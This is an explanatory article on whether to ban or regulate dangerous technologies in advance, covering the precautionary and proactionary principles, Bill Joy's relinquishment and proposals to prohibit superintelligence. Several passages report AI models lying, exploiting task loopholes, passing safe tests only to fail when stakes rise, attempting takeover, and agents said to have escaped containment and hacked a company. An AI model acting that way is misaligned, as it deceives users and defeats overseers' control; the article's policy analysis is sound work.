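# Prohibition or anticipatory regulation of powerful new technologies

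## The choice between banning a technology and regulating it in advance

A society that expects a new technology to be dangerous can forbid it, permit it under conditions, or leave people free to use it and deal with any harm afterwards. For example, a government could make it a crime to plant a new genetically modified crop, license a company to sell the seed once the crop has passed safety tests, or let farmers plant it freely and leave any neighbour whose land is harmed to sue for damages.

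Governments face this choice with crops, chemicals, reactors and medicines. Transhumanists and libertarians, who have strong reasons to oppose restrictions on technology, have argued about it among themselves for decades. Some now want an international ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), while others think such a ban would be a disaster.

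### A scale of strictness

The main options run from the strictest to the most permissive as follows.

| Option | The rule | Applied to the crop |
|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | People give up a whole line of technology, including the pursuit of the knowledge behind it | Laboratories stop studying how to alter plant genes |
| Prohibition | Nobody may develop or use the technology, permanently or until a stated condition is met | Nobody may breed or plant the crop |
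| Moratorium | Everyone halts for a time, with a date or condition for resuming | Nobody plants for five years while ecologists study the effects |
| Anticipatory regulation | Developers may proceed under binding conditions, which the state sets before serious harm occurs | The company may sell seed that has passed the required tests |
| Permissionless innovation | Anyone may proceed, and the law deals with harm after it appears | Farmers plant, and courts award damages to anyone they injure |

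"Relinquishment" is the computer scientist Bill Joy's word, from an essay of 2000.

Many options lie between banning a technology and leaving it unregulated. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, describes four grades of precaution that the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished. The mildest is only that scientific uncertainty should not rule out regulation. The second adds a margin of safety, keeping an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires developers to use the best available technology unless they can show that their activity poses no appreciable risk. The strictest forbids the activity unless its supporters can show this. Sunstein also lists lighter tools, including economic incentives and compulsory disclosure. California's Proposition 65, for example, makes businesses disclose exposure to carcinogens.

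Stewart's list also shows that prohibition and licensing can be hard to tell apart. On paper, a ban that lifts once a developer proves the technology safe looks like a licence with a very strict condition. In practice, the two differ in whether anyone could meet that condition now.

At the permissive end, courts must still decide who pays for what. The futurist Max More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, describes the common law as holding people liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. More, an opponent of precaution, likens precautionary rules to a preliminary injunction (a court order that halts an activity before trial) issued without a court. The comparison is hostile, but it does show that licences and bans act on a forecast of harm, before the injury that liability requires.

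Countries are more cautious about some risks than others. Sunstein cites a comparison by Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers, who found Europe more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but at that stage people know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time the effects are plain, he wrote, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

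A technology becomes more expensive to change as other things develop around it. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point to Collingridge's central example, "entrenchment", in which technologies come to depend on one another as they spread, making each harder to change. Companies, workers and customers also come to benefit from keeping things as they are. Cars became entrenched in this way, with millions of polluting vehicles on the road before governments began to clean them up.

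The dilemma creates a different risk for each option. An early ban takes effect while the technology is still easy to control but little is known about its effects, so it may stop something harmless. Liability takes effect once more is known, but by then the technology may be too entrenched to change. Anticipatory regulation means setting rules early and revising them as evidence comes in. It works only if the early rules address roughly the right danger and regulators can revise them in practice.

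Collingridge still thought control was possible. As Genus and Stirling explain, he wanted societies to keep their decisions correctable by maintaining several technical options at once, choosing designs that tolerate error, and preferring many small units over a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. But Liebert and Schmidt remark that applying his criteria strictly might mean developing no new technologies at all.

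Past efforts to control technology have also gone better than the dilemma in its starkest form would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews some forty years of experience with environmental and safety risks and finds three situations in which control has worked comparatively well. In the first, the technology is new but does harm in a familiar way. A new factory process, for example, may emit a pollutant that chemists already understand. In the second, engineers and regulators have built caution into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation. In the third, the risks arise from scientific research itself, before anyone deploys the results.

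Nuclear power is an important test because Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma most strongly. The article attributes roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010 alone from the pollution of coal-fired power stations. These figures are evidence against the claim that nobody can manage a complex and dangerous technology. They are less relevant to technologies whose failures would be both sudden and irreversible, and the article's optimism is limited to cases where nature leaves enough room for controls to lag and then catch up. Control has been less successful where the mechanism of harm was newly discovered, where the danger depended on how people responded to the innovation, and where the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities.

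### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers can invoke the precautionary principle to act before the evidence is complete. West Germany adopted a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in its environmental policy in the 1970s, and versions of the principle have since appeared in at least fourteen international documents.

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The principle therefore applies only when the possible damage is grave and the measures are worth their cost.

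In January 1998 a group of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others went further at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The organiser, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The damage need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement omits the clause about cost. Under the statement, the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

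Writers usually cite the Rio Declaration for the weak form of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against a threat. They usually cite the Wingspread Statement for the strong form, under which a technology's backers must show that it is safe before anyone may use it.

That division is less tidy than it looks. Ahteensuu, in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle*, finds four different tests in use:

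- whether regulators need some scientific evidence of a hazard, or only a conceivable disaster;
- who carries the burden of proof;
- whether precaution is merely permitted or is a duty;
- whether regulators may weigh the costs and benefits of acting.

A rule can be strong on one test and weak on another, so Ahteensuu would drop the two labels and name the test. The burden of proof is the most useful of the four for comparing bans with licences, because it determines what happens when nobody knows whether a technology is safe. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defends the strong form and defines it as an approach that shifts the burden of proof on safety. The philosopher Neil Manson, whom Ahteensuu quotes, calls the weak form "burden-removing", because regulators no longer have to prove harm to the usual scientific standard and can act on reasonable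 suspicion. He calls the strong form "burden-adding", because developers take on a new duty.

The weight of that duty depends on what developers must show, which the Wingspread statement leaves open. If they had to rule out every possible harm, the strong form would amount to prohibition, because nobody can test for a danger that nobody has thought of. If they only had to pass tests for hazards that experts can identify, it would amount to licensing. The weak form removes one excuse for doing nothing, but leaves a government to choose between a warning label, a safety standard and a ban.

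### Transhumanism, libertarianism and the extropians

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) describes it as a loosely defined movement, about two decades old at the time, with interests ranging from genetic engineering to superintelligent machines. Its members want these technologies to be developed soon and made available to everyone. But Bostrom denies that transhumanism implies optimism about technology. He considers its most important requirement to be avoiding existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, since humans cannot improve themselves if they are extinct. Transhumanists can therefore use their own principles to argue both for developing technology quickly and for restraining it.

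Libertarianism is the family of political views that gives individual liberty and property strong priority over state power, though libertarians differ over how strong that priority should be. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (1997), a message to an internet mailing list, More doubted that any view allowing taxation could count as libertarian. He noted that even the novelist Ayn Rand, who accepted a minimal state, looked for ways to fund it through fees and lotteries. Others use the word more loosely, to include people who would tolerate a small state funded by taxes. Libertarians of either sort accept the enforcement of property rights, so they object far less to a lawsuit over damage that has already happened than to a permit that an innovator must obtain first.

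The two outlooks met among the extropians, a mostly American circle named after "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces the circle to *Extropy*, a magazine that More and Tom Morrow launched in 1988, and to the Extropy Institute, which they founded in 1992. The circle's mailing list mattered more than the magazine or the institute. Regulars in the 1990s included the economist Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student. Bostrom also took part, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast for building superintelligence.

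According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the magazine promoted libertarian politics from its first issue, and most people on the list shared its radical libertarianism. In 1997 More nevertheless insisted that the Extropian Principles, the circle's statement of values, did not require libertarianism. In his view, someone who loved free markets but favoured taxes to pay for school vouchers and intergovernmental action on global warming could be an extropian, though not a libertarian.

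In the same exchange, Bostrom raised the harder case of someone who believed that only a world dictatorship could prevent a disaster with nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms) that would end life on Earth. He asked whether that person could be an extropian. More's answer was no under anything like normal assumptions, but he conceded that someone who really held this belief might support such a regime temporarily while looking for something better. He doubted that anyone on the list believed this.

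Nearly three decades later the circle has split over a similar question. On 9 January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the artist Natasha Vita-More held an online debate about the future of AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with the enthusiasts, reports that Yudkowsky called for a global treaty against superintelligence, with the United States and China prepared to bomb data centres in countries that defied it. More replied that everyone now alive is dying of ageing and that advanced AI could help to prevent it. Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards and defences such as vaccines against engineered diseases. On her page for the event, *Human+ AI*, Vita-More accuses Yudkowsky of treating speculation as prediction.

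The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, published a model international agreement in November 2025. Its premise, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

### Three positions and a mixed one

Prohibitionists hold that some technologies are too dangerous for anyone to develop, at least until a stated condition is met. Joy's relinquishment and Yudkowsky's treaty are examples. Defenders of permissionless innovation would allow new technologies by default and deal with harms as they appear. Under More's similar proactionary principle, people are presumed free to innovate, and anyone who would restrict them is expected to justify the restriction. Supporters of anticipatory regulation would let development continue under binding rules that take effect before serious harm occurs.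 Those who hold the mixed position would restrict a few especially dangerous technologies, leave most others free, and speed up protective inventions so that defences arrive first. They call that ordering differential technological development.

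## The case for prohibition, from Bill Joy to the proposed ban on superintelligence

In April 2000, the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, in which Bill Joy urged scientists and engineers to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge (Joy, 2000). Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems and had helped create the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and the programming language Java. He traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent robots and so become nearly immortal. Joy had thought of such machines as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record.

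Joy then read the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to replace humanity through ordinary competition. Robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Kurzweil's book contained a passage about people who depend so heavily on machines that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy found merit in the passage and was disturbed to learn that it came from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber.

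### Joy's argument for relinquishment

Joy begins by observing that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a single replicating device could become many. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables machines or brings down a service. A self-copying organism or robot would do its damage in the physical world.

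Joy feared that genetics could lead to an engineered plague. His fear about nanotechnology came from Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of "assemblers", machines that build objects molecule by molecule. Drexler had warned that artificial bacteria might outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere in days.

The second step in Joy's argument is that individuals could cause such a disaster, because they would have a destructive power that only states had held before. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons usually took large programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would require neither rare materials nor large programmes, and wrote that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them". Kaczynski, a mathematician, had killed three people with bombs and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought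 the world was lucky that Kaczynski was not a molecular biologist.

Joy thought commerce made the problem worse. Governments developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and nobody profits from publicising the dangers. Each advance would look sensible on its own while the total power of the technologies grew. Joy saw the atomic bomb as a warning that work can continue after the reason for it has gone. Physicists started building it because they feared Hitler would get one first, yet they carried on after Germany's defeat. He thought competition and habit would drive work on the new technologies even without a war.

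Joy considered two ways to escape the danger without stopping research. One was to settle other planets, but that would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. The other was to build defences. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanotechnological devices that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He thought that defences against genetic and robotic threats would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats. He concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

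Joy reaches his conclusion by ruling out the alternatives, but his case against one of them, defences, is thin. His two main examples are Drexler's hypothetical shield and the Reagan administration's plan to intercept Soviet missiles. Neither is much like an air filter, which cannot replicate and does no great harm if it fails. His objection is more convincing against defences that must be as powerful and independent as the threats they fight. In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil made defensive technology the main alternative to broad relinquishment.

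Joy also never lists what people should give up. He thought that golden rice, which has added vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took care, and he welcomed the prospect of genetic cures. Some of the knowledge behind those cures would also help someone design a plague. He wrote that people could work out what to relinquish if they first agreed on what they wanted as a species, but admitted they lacked the collective wisdom for this.

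Joy's values were far from the transhumanists'. He doubted that near-immortality was worth a higher risk of extinction, or that endless economic growth would make people happy. In a rebuttal, Max More rejected relinquishment altogether.

### How Joy would check compliance

Joy expected verification to be difficult but possible. He wrote that the difficulty depends on how hard it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Nuclear weapons were a fairly easy case, because military and civilian uses were reasonably separate and inspectors could measure radioactivity. The military and civilian uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are not separate in this way.

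Joy called for inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering online activity as well as laboratories. Companies would have to reveal commercial secrets, so he suggested new protections for intellectual property. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and would report violations "even at high personal cost". He foresaw strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom, but thought the protection was worth that loss. He took hope from the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, although the treaty that followed in 1972 has never had its own inspectorate.

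These measures fit poorly with his second step. If one person with the right knowledge can start a plague, an oath that nearly everyone keeps does not remove the danger. Home laboratories are also harder for inspectors to find than large factories. If Joy is right that knowledge alone is enough, relinquishment is more desirable but also harder to enforce.

### Joy's forecasts

Joy dated several of his predictions. He expected molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, to mature and become enormously lucrative by about 2010, but the chip industry stayed with silicon. He also thought the "enabling breakthrough to assemblers" was quite likely within 20 years, or by about 2020. Nobody had built one of Drexler's self-replicating assemblers by then. Joy predicted only a breakthrough towards them and did not say what would count as one, but on an ordinary reading the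 forecast failed.

His forecast for robotics has held up better. Joy thought advances in computing power could make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, cites similar forecasts in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Forecasters with good records gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans in all areas, within two to five years. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in about five years unless something changes its course.

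Both are forecasts about software. Software is easy to copy, but the chips and power stations it needs are not, so it has not brought the physical self-replication that Joy feared most.

A government that had followed Joy's advice in 2000 would have restricted nanotechnology to prevent a disaster that has not come close to happening. It would also have restricted AI decades before anyone knew what form the danger might take. Early bans carry this risk, which is one side of Collingridge's dilemma. Joy could answer that precautions against an uncertain disaster may be worth taking even if the disaster never comes, but that argument requires some estimate of how likely the disaster was. He offered only two rough estimates, both of humanity's overall chances. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil put the chance of survival at better than even.

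### Superintelligence as an exception

A newer case for prohibition concerns only superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI. The quoted wording appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and other colleagues of theirs at MIRI.

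The argument starts from how developers make AI. As Yudkowsky (2026) explains in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, engineers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the system's aims from those numbers or set its aims by hand, so it may end up with goals that nobody chose. If it were also far more capable than people, it might kill them to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

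As evidence that developers lack control, Scher and colleagues point to models that lie to users, exploit loopholes in their tasks and answer requests that their makers tried to block. These failures show that present training methods are unreliable. They do not show that every better method will fail too, or that a hostile system would defeat humanity. Lawfare's review of the book finds three matters unsettled:

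- how hard alignment is (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend);
- whether a misaligned AI could actually overthrow humanity;
- what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold views about other technologies that many libertarians would share. On the book's website, in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they write that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seems to them to kill far more people by delaying medicines than it saves by blocking dangerous ones. They also blame zoning rules for expensive housing, and regulation for essentially destroying the American nuclear power industry. They present these claims as opinions and give no figures. They suggest that anyone who worries that a ban on superintelligence would slow progress should speed it up elsewhere, by building nuclear plants and letting biochemists do more experiments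 to make people healthier, stronger and smarter. Joy had questioned the desire for such things, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares keep most of the transhumanist programme and leave out superintelligence.

They make the exception because of how far the harm would reach. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, Yudkowsky would by default leave the matter to them and the company. If it endangers bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities or countries can try different laws and people can choose where to live. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, he thinks treaties should cover it. Greenhouse gases and engineered viruses would also belong in this last group, so prohibiting superintelligence outright needs a further argument. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the harm would be total and final.

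The ban would have to be worldwide, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built in California. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that states should not intervene without strong reason, that superintelligence easily justifies intervention, and that governments must not build it either. Yudkowsky would allow only states to strike data centres, and only after diplomacy had failed. He rejects violence by individuals, partly because it would not work. If one company closed, others would buy its chips and hire its researchers.

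### Why the first failure could not be corrected

Engineers usually learn from their failures and try again. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that nobody would get a second try at artificial superintelligence (ASI), because the first sufficiently serious failure would leave no one alive to learn from it. He uses three historical cases to show why precautions often fail to remove this problem.

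The first is Viking 1, an American lander that had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Engineers had designed it to accept software updates by radio, since nobody could go and repair it. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they permanently lost contact with the lander and could not send a correction.

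In the second case, NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours most likely leaked through a valve, built up during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics, had flown earlier probes and could run tests on Earth, but no test reproduced the eleven months in space.

The third is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929, based on the lessons of the First World War. French commanders expected the Ardennes forest to delay an invasion long enough for them to bring up troops. German forces got through faster than expected, and France fell before it could use what it had learned.

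Yudkowsky argues that AI developers face all these difficulties at once. They can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone. A system strong enough to do so differs from the tested ones in that respect, and may know this. He compares the problem to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when an intelligent thief can tell which sum is worth stealing. A method of control might therefore pass every safe test and then fail the first time that failure would kill everyone. Some people hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. Yudkowsky answers that if this arrangement broke down, there would be no second try at that either. His answer resembles Joy's objection to Drexler's shield, since in both cases the proposed defence is as dangerous as the thing it guards against.

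Several AI safety researchers think this way of describing the problem undervalues what people can learn in advance. One reader collected their earlier remarks in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Paul Christiano expects developers to learn a lot about alignment through experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks notes that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to improve their methods. Joe Carlsmith adds that developers could learn from non-catastrophic failures, including attempts by AI systems to take over.

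Yudkowsky agrees that such failures are instructive. NASA learned from earlier probes too, and the Mars Observer might have failed sooner without them. The two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still be true of stronger ones, and historical analogies cannot settle that. Another commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and its plan worked.

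Having only one try makes failure more serious but does not make it likely. To argue that failure is likely, Yudkowsky makes a separate claim, that alignment is far beyond current science. He likens building a safe superintelligence to asking NASA in the 1970s to make a contagious virus that stops ageing. No amount of careful engineering would have helped, because nobody knew what such a virus would look like.

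Scher and colleagues also argue, for people who find this too pessimistic, that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because societies take strict measures against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people, as in the nuclear industry. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. An opinion survey is weak evidence about an event that has never happened, but this argument requires only that the risk not be tiny.

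The case for prohibition also depends on a halt reducing the risk, which will happen only if people use the time well. Scher and colleagues think solving alignment could take decades. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online material for *Chapter 13*, accept that a monitoring regime cannot last forever and that humanity will need some other way out. One of their suggestions is to make humans smarter so that they can solve alignment themselves.

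### The Superintelligence Statement

On 22 October 2025 FLI released a demand that people could support without accepting all of this. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the launch that day. The Statement is one sentence long, and Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives its text. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which is not to end until two conditions hold:

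1. there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
2. there is "strong public buy-in".

FLI defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues set a higher threshold, defining it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

Both conditions must hold, so superintelligence would remain illegal if scientists agreed it was safe but the public did not want it. The Statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how to measure public support. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called it a moratorium. In practice, the Statement would prohibit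 all development of superintelligence until its conditions were met, with no permit for which developers could apply, so it is a prohibition with stated conditions for ending it.

More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of that newsletter, including five Nobel laureates. Among them were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The signatories do not all agree on whether superintelligence should ever be built. Bengio wrote of what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while the historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary". Because the text is short, both those who want to delay the technology and those who would rather never have it can sign.

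In an American opinion poll that FLI published with the Statement, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation of AI. Only 5% supported current, unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but people who reject unregulated development do not necessarily support a ban. The 64% figure better measures support for the Statement's first condition.

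By September 2026 the campaign had reached legislatures. Andrea Miotti of the non-profit ControlAI reported that the British MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit superintelligence, and that two American legislators, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, had announced a similar bill. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were by then calling for developers to pace their work. Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that developing superintelligence more slowly would still produce it.

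### Aguirre's proposal to keep AI as a tool

Seven months before the Statement, Aguirre proposed a more detailed line between forbidden and permitted AI. He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A chess program is highly intelligent within one narrow task, and a chatbot that answers questions under close supervision is general but not very autonomous. Aguirre would allow systems like these, which he calls "Tool AI", and "close the gates" to systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people.

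Governments would do this in four ways. They would require developers to measure and report the computation they use. They would set hard caps on the computation used to train a model and to run it, enforced partly through security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection from it. Finally, regulators would set requirements according to risk, and developers of the most dangerous systems would have to guarantee safety and controllability before developing them. The proposal combines a prohibition with anticipatory regulation and liability, and uses each for a different level of danger.

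Aguirre's reasons are also broader than Yudkowsky's. He expects that even if developers solved alignment, AGI would concentrate power in a few companies, automate much of the economy quickly and push rival states towards war. He would reconsider only once people had the scientific understanding and institutions to proceed safely, and he wants humanity as a whole to make that decision deliberately.

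Autonomy is the weak point, because companies can add it to a permitted tool. Aguirre noted in March 2025 that autonomy still lagged behind the other two properties and that the major companies were working to change this. Miotti recounts that by the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and hacked into another company. A cap on computation is easier to check than a limit on autonomy, but it restricts autonomy only indirectly.

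### What each proposal would forbid

| Proposal | Forbidden | Still allowed | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Pursuit of the most dangerous knowledge in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | Other work in those fields | None stated |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Development of more capable general AI, and research that leads to it | Existing chatbots, and medical AI under supervision | A safe way forward, such as a solution to alignment |
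| Superintelligence Statement | Development of superintelligence | AI below that level | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public support |
| Aguirre | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and computation above the caps | Tool AI, under rules that match its risk | Adequate science and institutions, and a deliberate decision by humanity |

Joy's demand is the broadest, because it applies to knowledge in three fields that medicine and industry also depend on. The later proposals cover one kind of product, and those of Aguirre and of Yudkowsky and Soares also cover the chips needed to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the specialised chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and MIRI's draft treaty sets out this idea in detail. Most people own no such chips and would notice little change.

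But Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict knowledge too. In *Why a research ban?* they propose outlawing the publication of more powerful and efficient AI algorithms. They point out that a single 2017 paper set off the development of today's language models by describing an algorithm that made training practical on specialised commercial chips. A few more such advances might let people train dangerous AI on ordinary computers. They expect a legal ban to deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and would leave the rest to police and intelligence agencies. The percentage is a guess, and the ban would be hard to confine to dangerous work, since a more efficient algorithm can also make a medical tool cheaper.

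This research ban is meant to keep AI from reaching the situation Joy described. He thought people would soon need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, to cause a catastrophe. Building the most powerful AI still takes thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can detect. Yudkowsky and Soares say meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years if research continues. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers to enforce the ban, which would make enforcement more intrusive and less effective.

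## The case for freedom to innovate and Max More's proactionary principle

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to act before AI research becomes too hard to police. Max More thought the technologies Joy feared were already impossible to police in 2000. He replied to Joy's *Wired* essay that May, a month after it appeared, arguing in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that relinquishment could not work and was unethical.

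### More's reply to Joy

Joy had hoped that humanity could agree on what to give up. More replied that six billion people would never give up technologies that had military uses and could provide the medicine and material comfort many of them badly needed. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though everyone feared them and inspectors could detect them fairly easily. He saw no way to stop every company, state and hidden group from working on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

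More thought partial compliance would be worse than none. Careful people would stop, which would leave the most powerful abilities to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He therefore wanted open societies to speed up, so that they could build defences against hostile nanomachines, decode engineered pathogens faster and find ways to limit a runaway AI. He did accept fine-grained relinquishment, an idea of Kurzweil's, in which developers give up particular dangerous designs when safer ones exist. Drexler, for example, had recommended nanomachines that stop working unless someone supplies them with a rare ingredient. But More did not think such limits were enough, because reckless developers would ignore them too.

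This argument works for technologies that protect whoever understands them. For example, a country that knows how a pathogen works can make a vaccine against it. The argument fails if the technology endangers its owner as much as its owner's enemies. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this is true of superintelligence, so a careful developer who built it first would only cause the disaster sooner. Max More was also arguing mainly against a halt that some countries observe and others ignore. He would need to claim in addition that a treaty enforced jointly by the great powers would fail.

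More's ethical objection began with a comparison to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. Relinquishment would plainly be right if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the risk of extinction, but More denied that it would do either. He put its chance of success at practically zero, and he counted among its harms the continued suffering of people with diseases, disabilities and ageing that the forbidden technologies might cure. Implants were already restoring hearing and sight to some patients.

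More also disagreed with Joy about values, writing that he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". Even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, he would not necessarily choose it, because he also valued the search for knowledge and people's intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress. He quoted Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who scorns cautious people for asking how man can be preserved, and asks instead how man can be overcome.

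Mountaineers and test pilots choose to risk their own lives, but extinction would also kill everyone who had refused the risk, which ought to trouble a defender of individual freedom. It would end the search for knowledge too, so even someone who cared only about progress would have reason to accept slower progress for more safety. More's point about survival is much stronger against a permanent ban, which could keep humanity alive but prevent the improvements he wants, than against a moratorium that people expect to end.

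More, like Joy, misjudged which danger would come first. He called genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and remarked that the prospect of AI seemed to recede with every step towards it. He expected people to avoid a conflict with intelligent machines by merging with them, through implants and economic ties, and thought merging would be safer if it happened early and continuously.

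### The components of the proactionary principle

In 2004 the Extropy Institute held a "Vital Progress Summit" at which participants criticised the precautionary principle and sought a replacement. The proactionary principle came out of that discussion, and More dated version 1.2 of it 29 July 2005. It begins with the claim that people's freedom to innovate is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. Under the principle, decision-makers must therefore count the losses from restrictions and missed opportunities as fully as they count direct harm. The text lists ten component principles, although More introduces them as nine.

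Half of the principles that make up More's proactionary principle concern procedure. Decision-makers should use structured forecasts and disinterested experts (objectivity), and should consider every reasonable alternative, including doing nothing (comprehensiveness). They should hear from everyone affected (openness) and use methods no more complex than necessary (simplicity). They should set a trigger for reconsidering the decision once conditions may have changed (renewal). A supporter of precaution could accept all of these, and renewal would suit a moratorium well.

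The other components favour innovators more clearly. Freedom to innovate, the first in More's principle, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Suppose a company develops a pesticide and nobody knows whether decades of exposure would harm people. The strong precautionary principle would require the company to show that the pesticide is safe before selling it. More's principle would let farmers spray it until the regulator showed that it was dangerous. But More sets no standard of proof, which leaves his rule as open-ended as the Wingspread Statement. If reasonable suspicion were enough, regulators could restrict almost as much as before.

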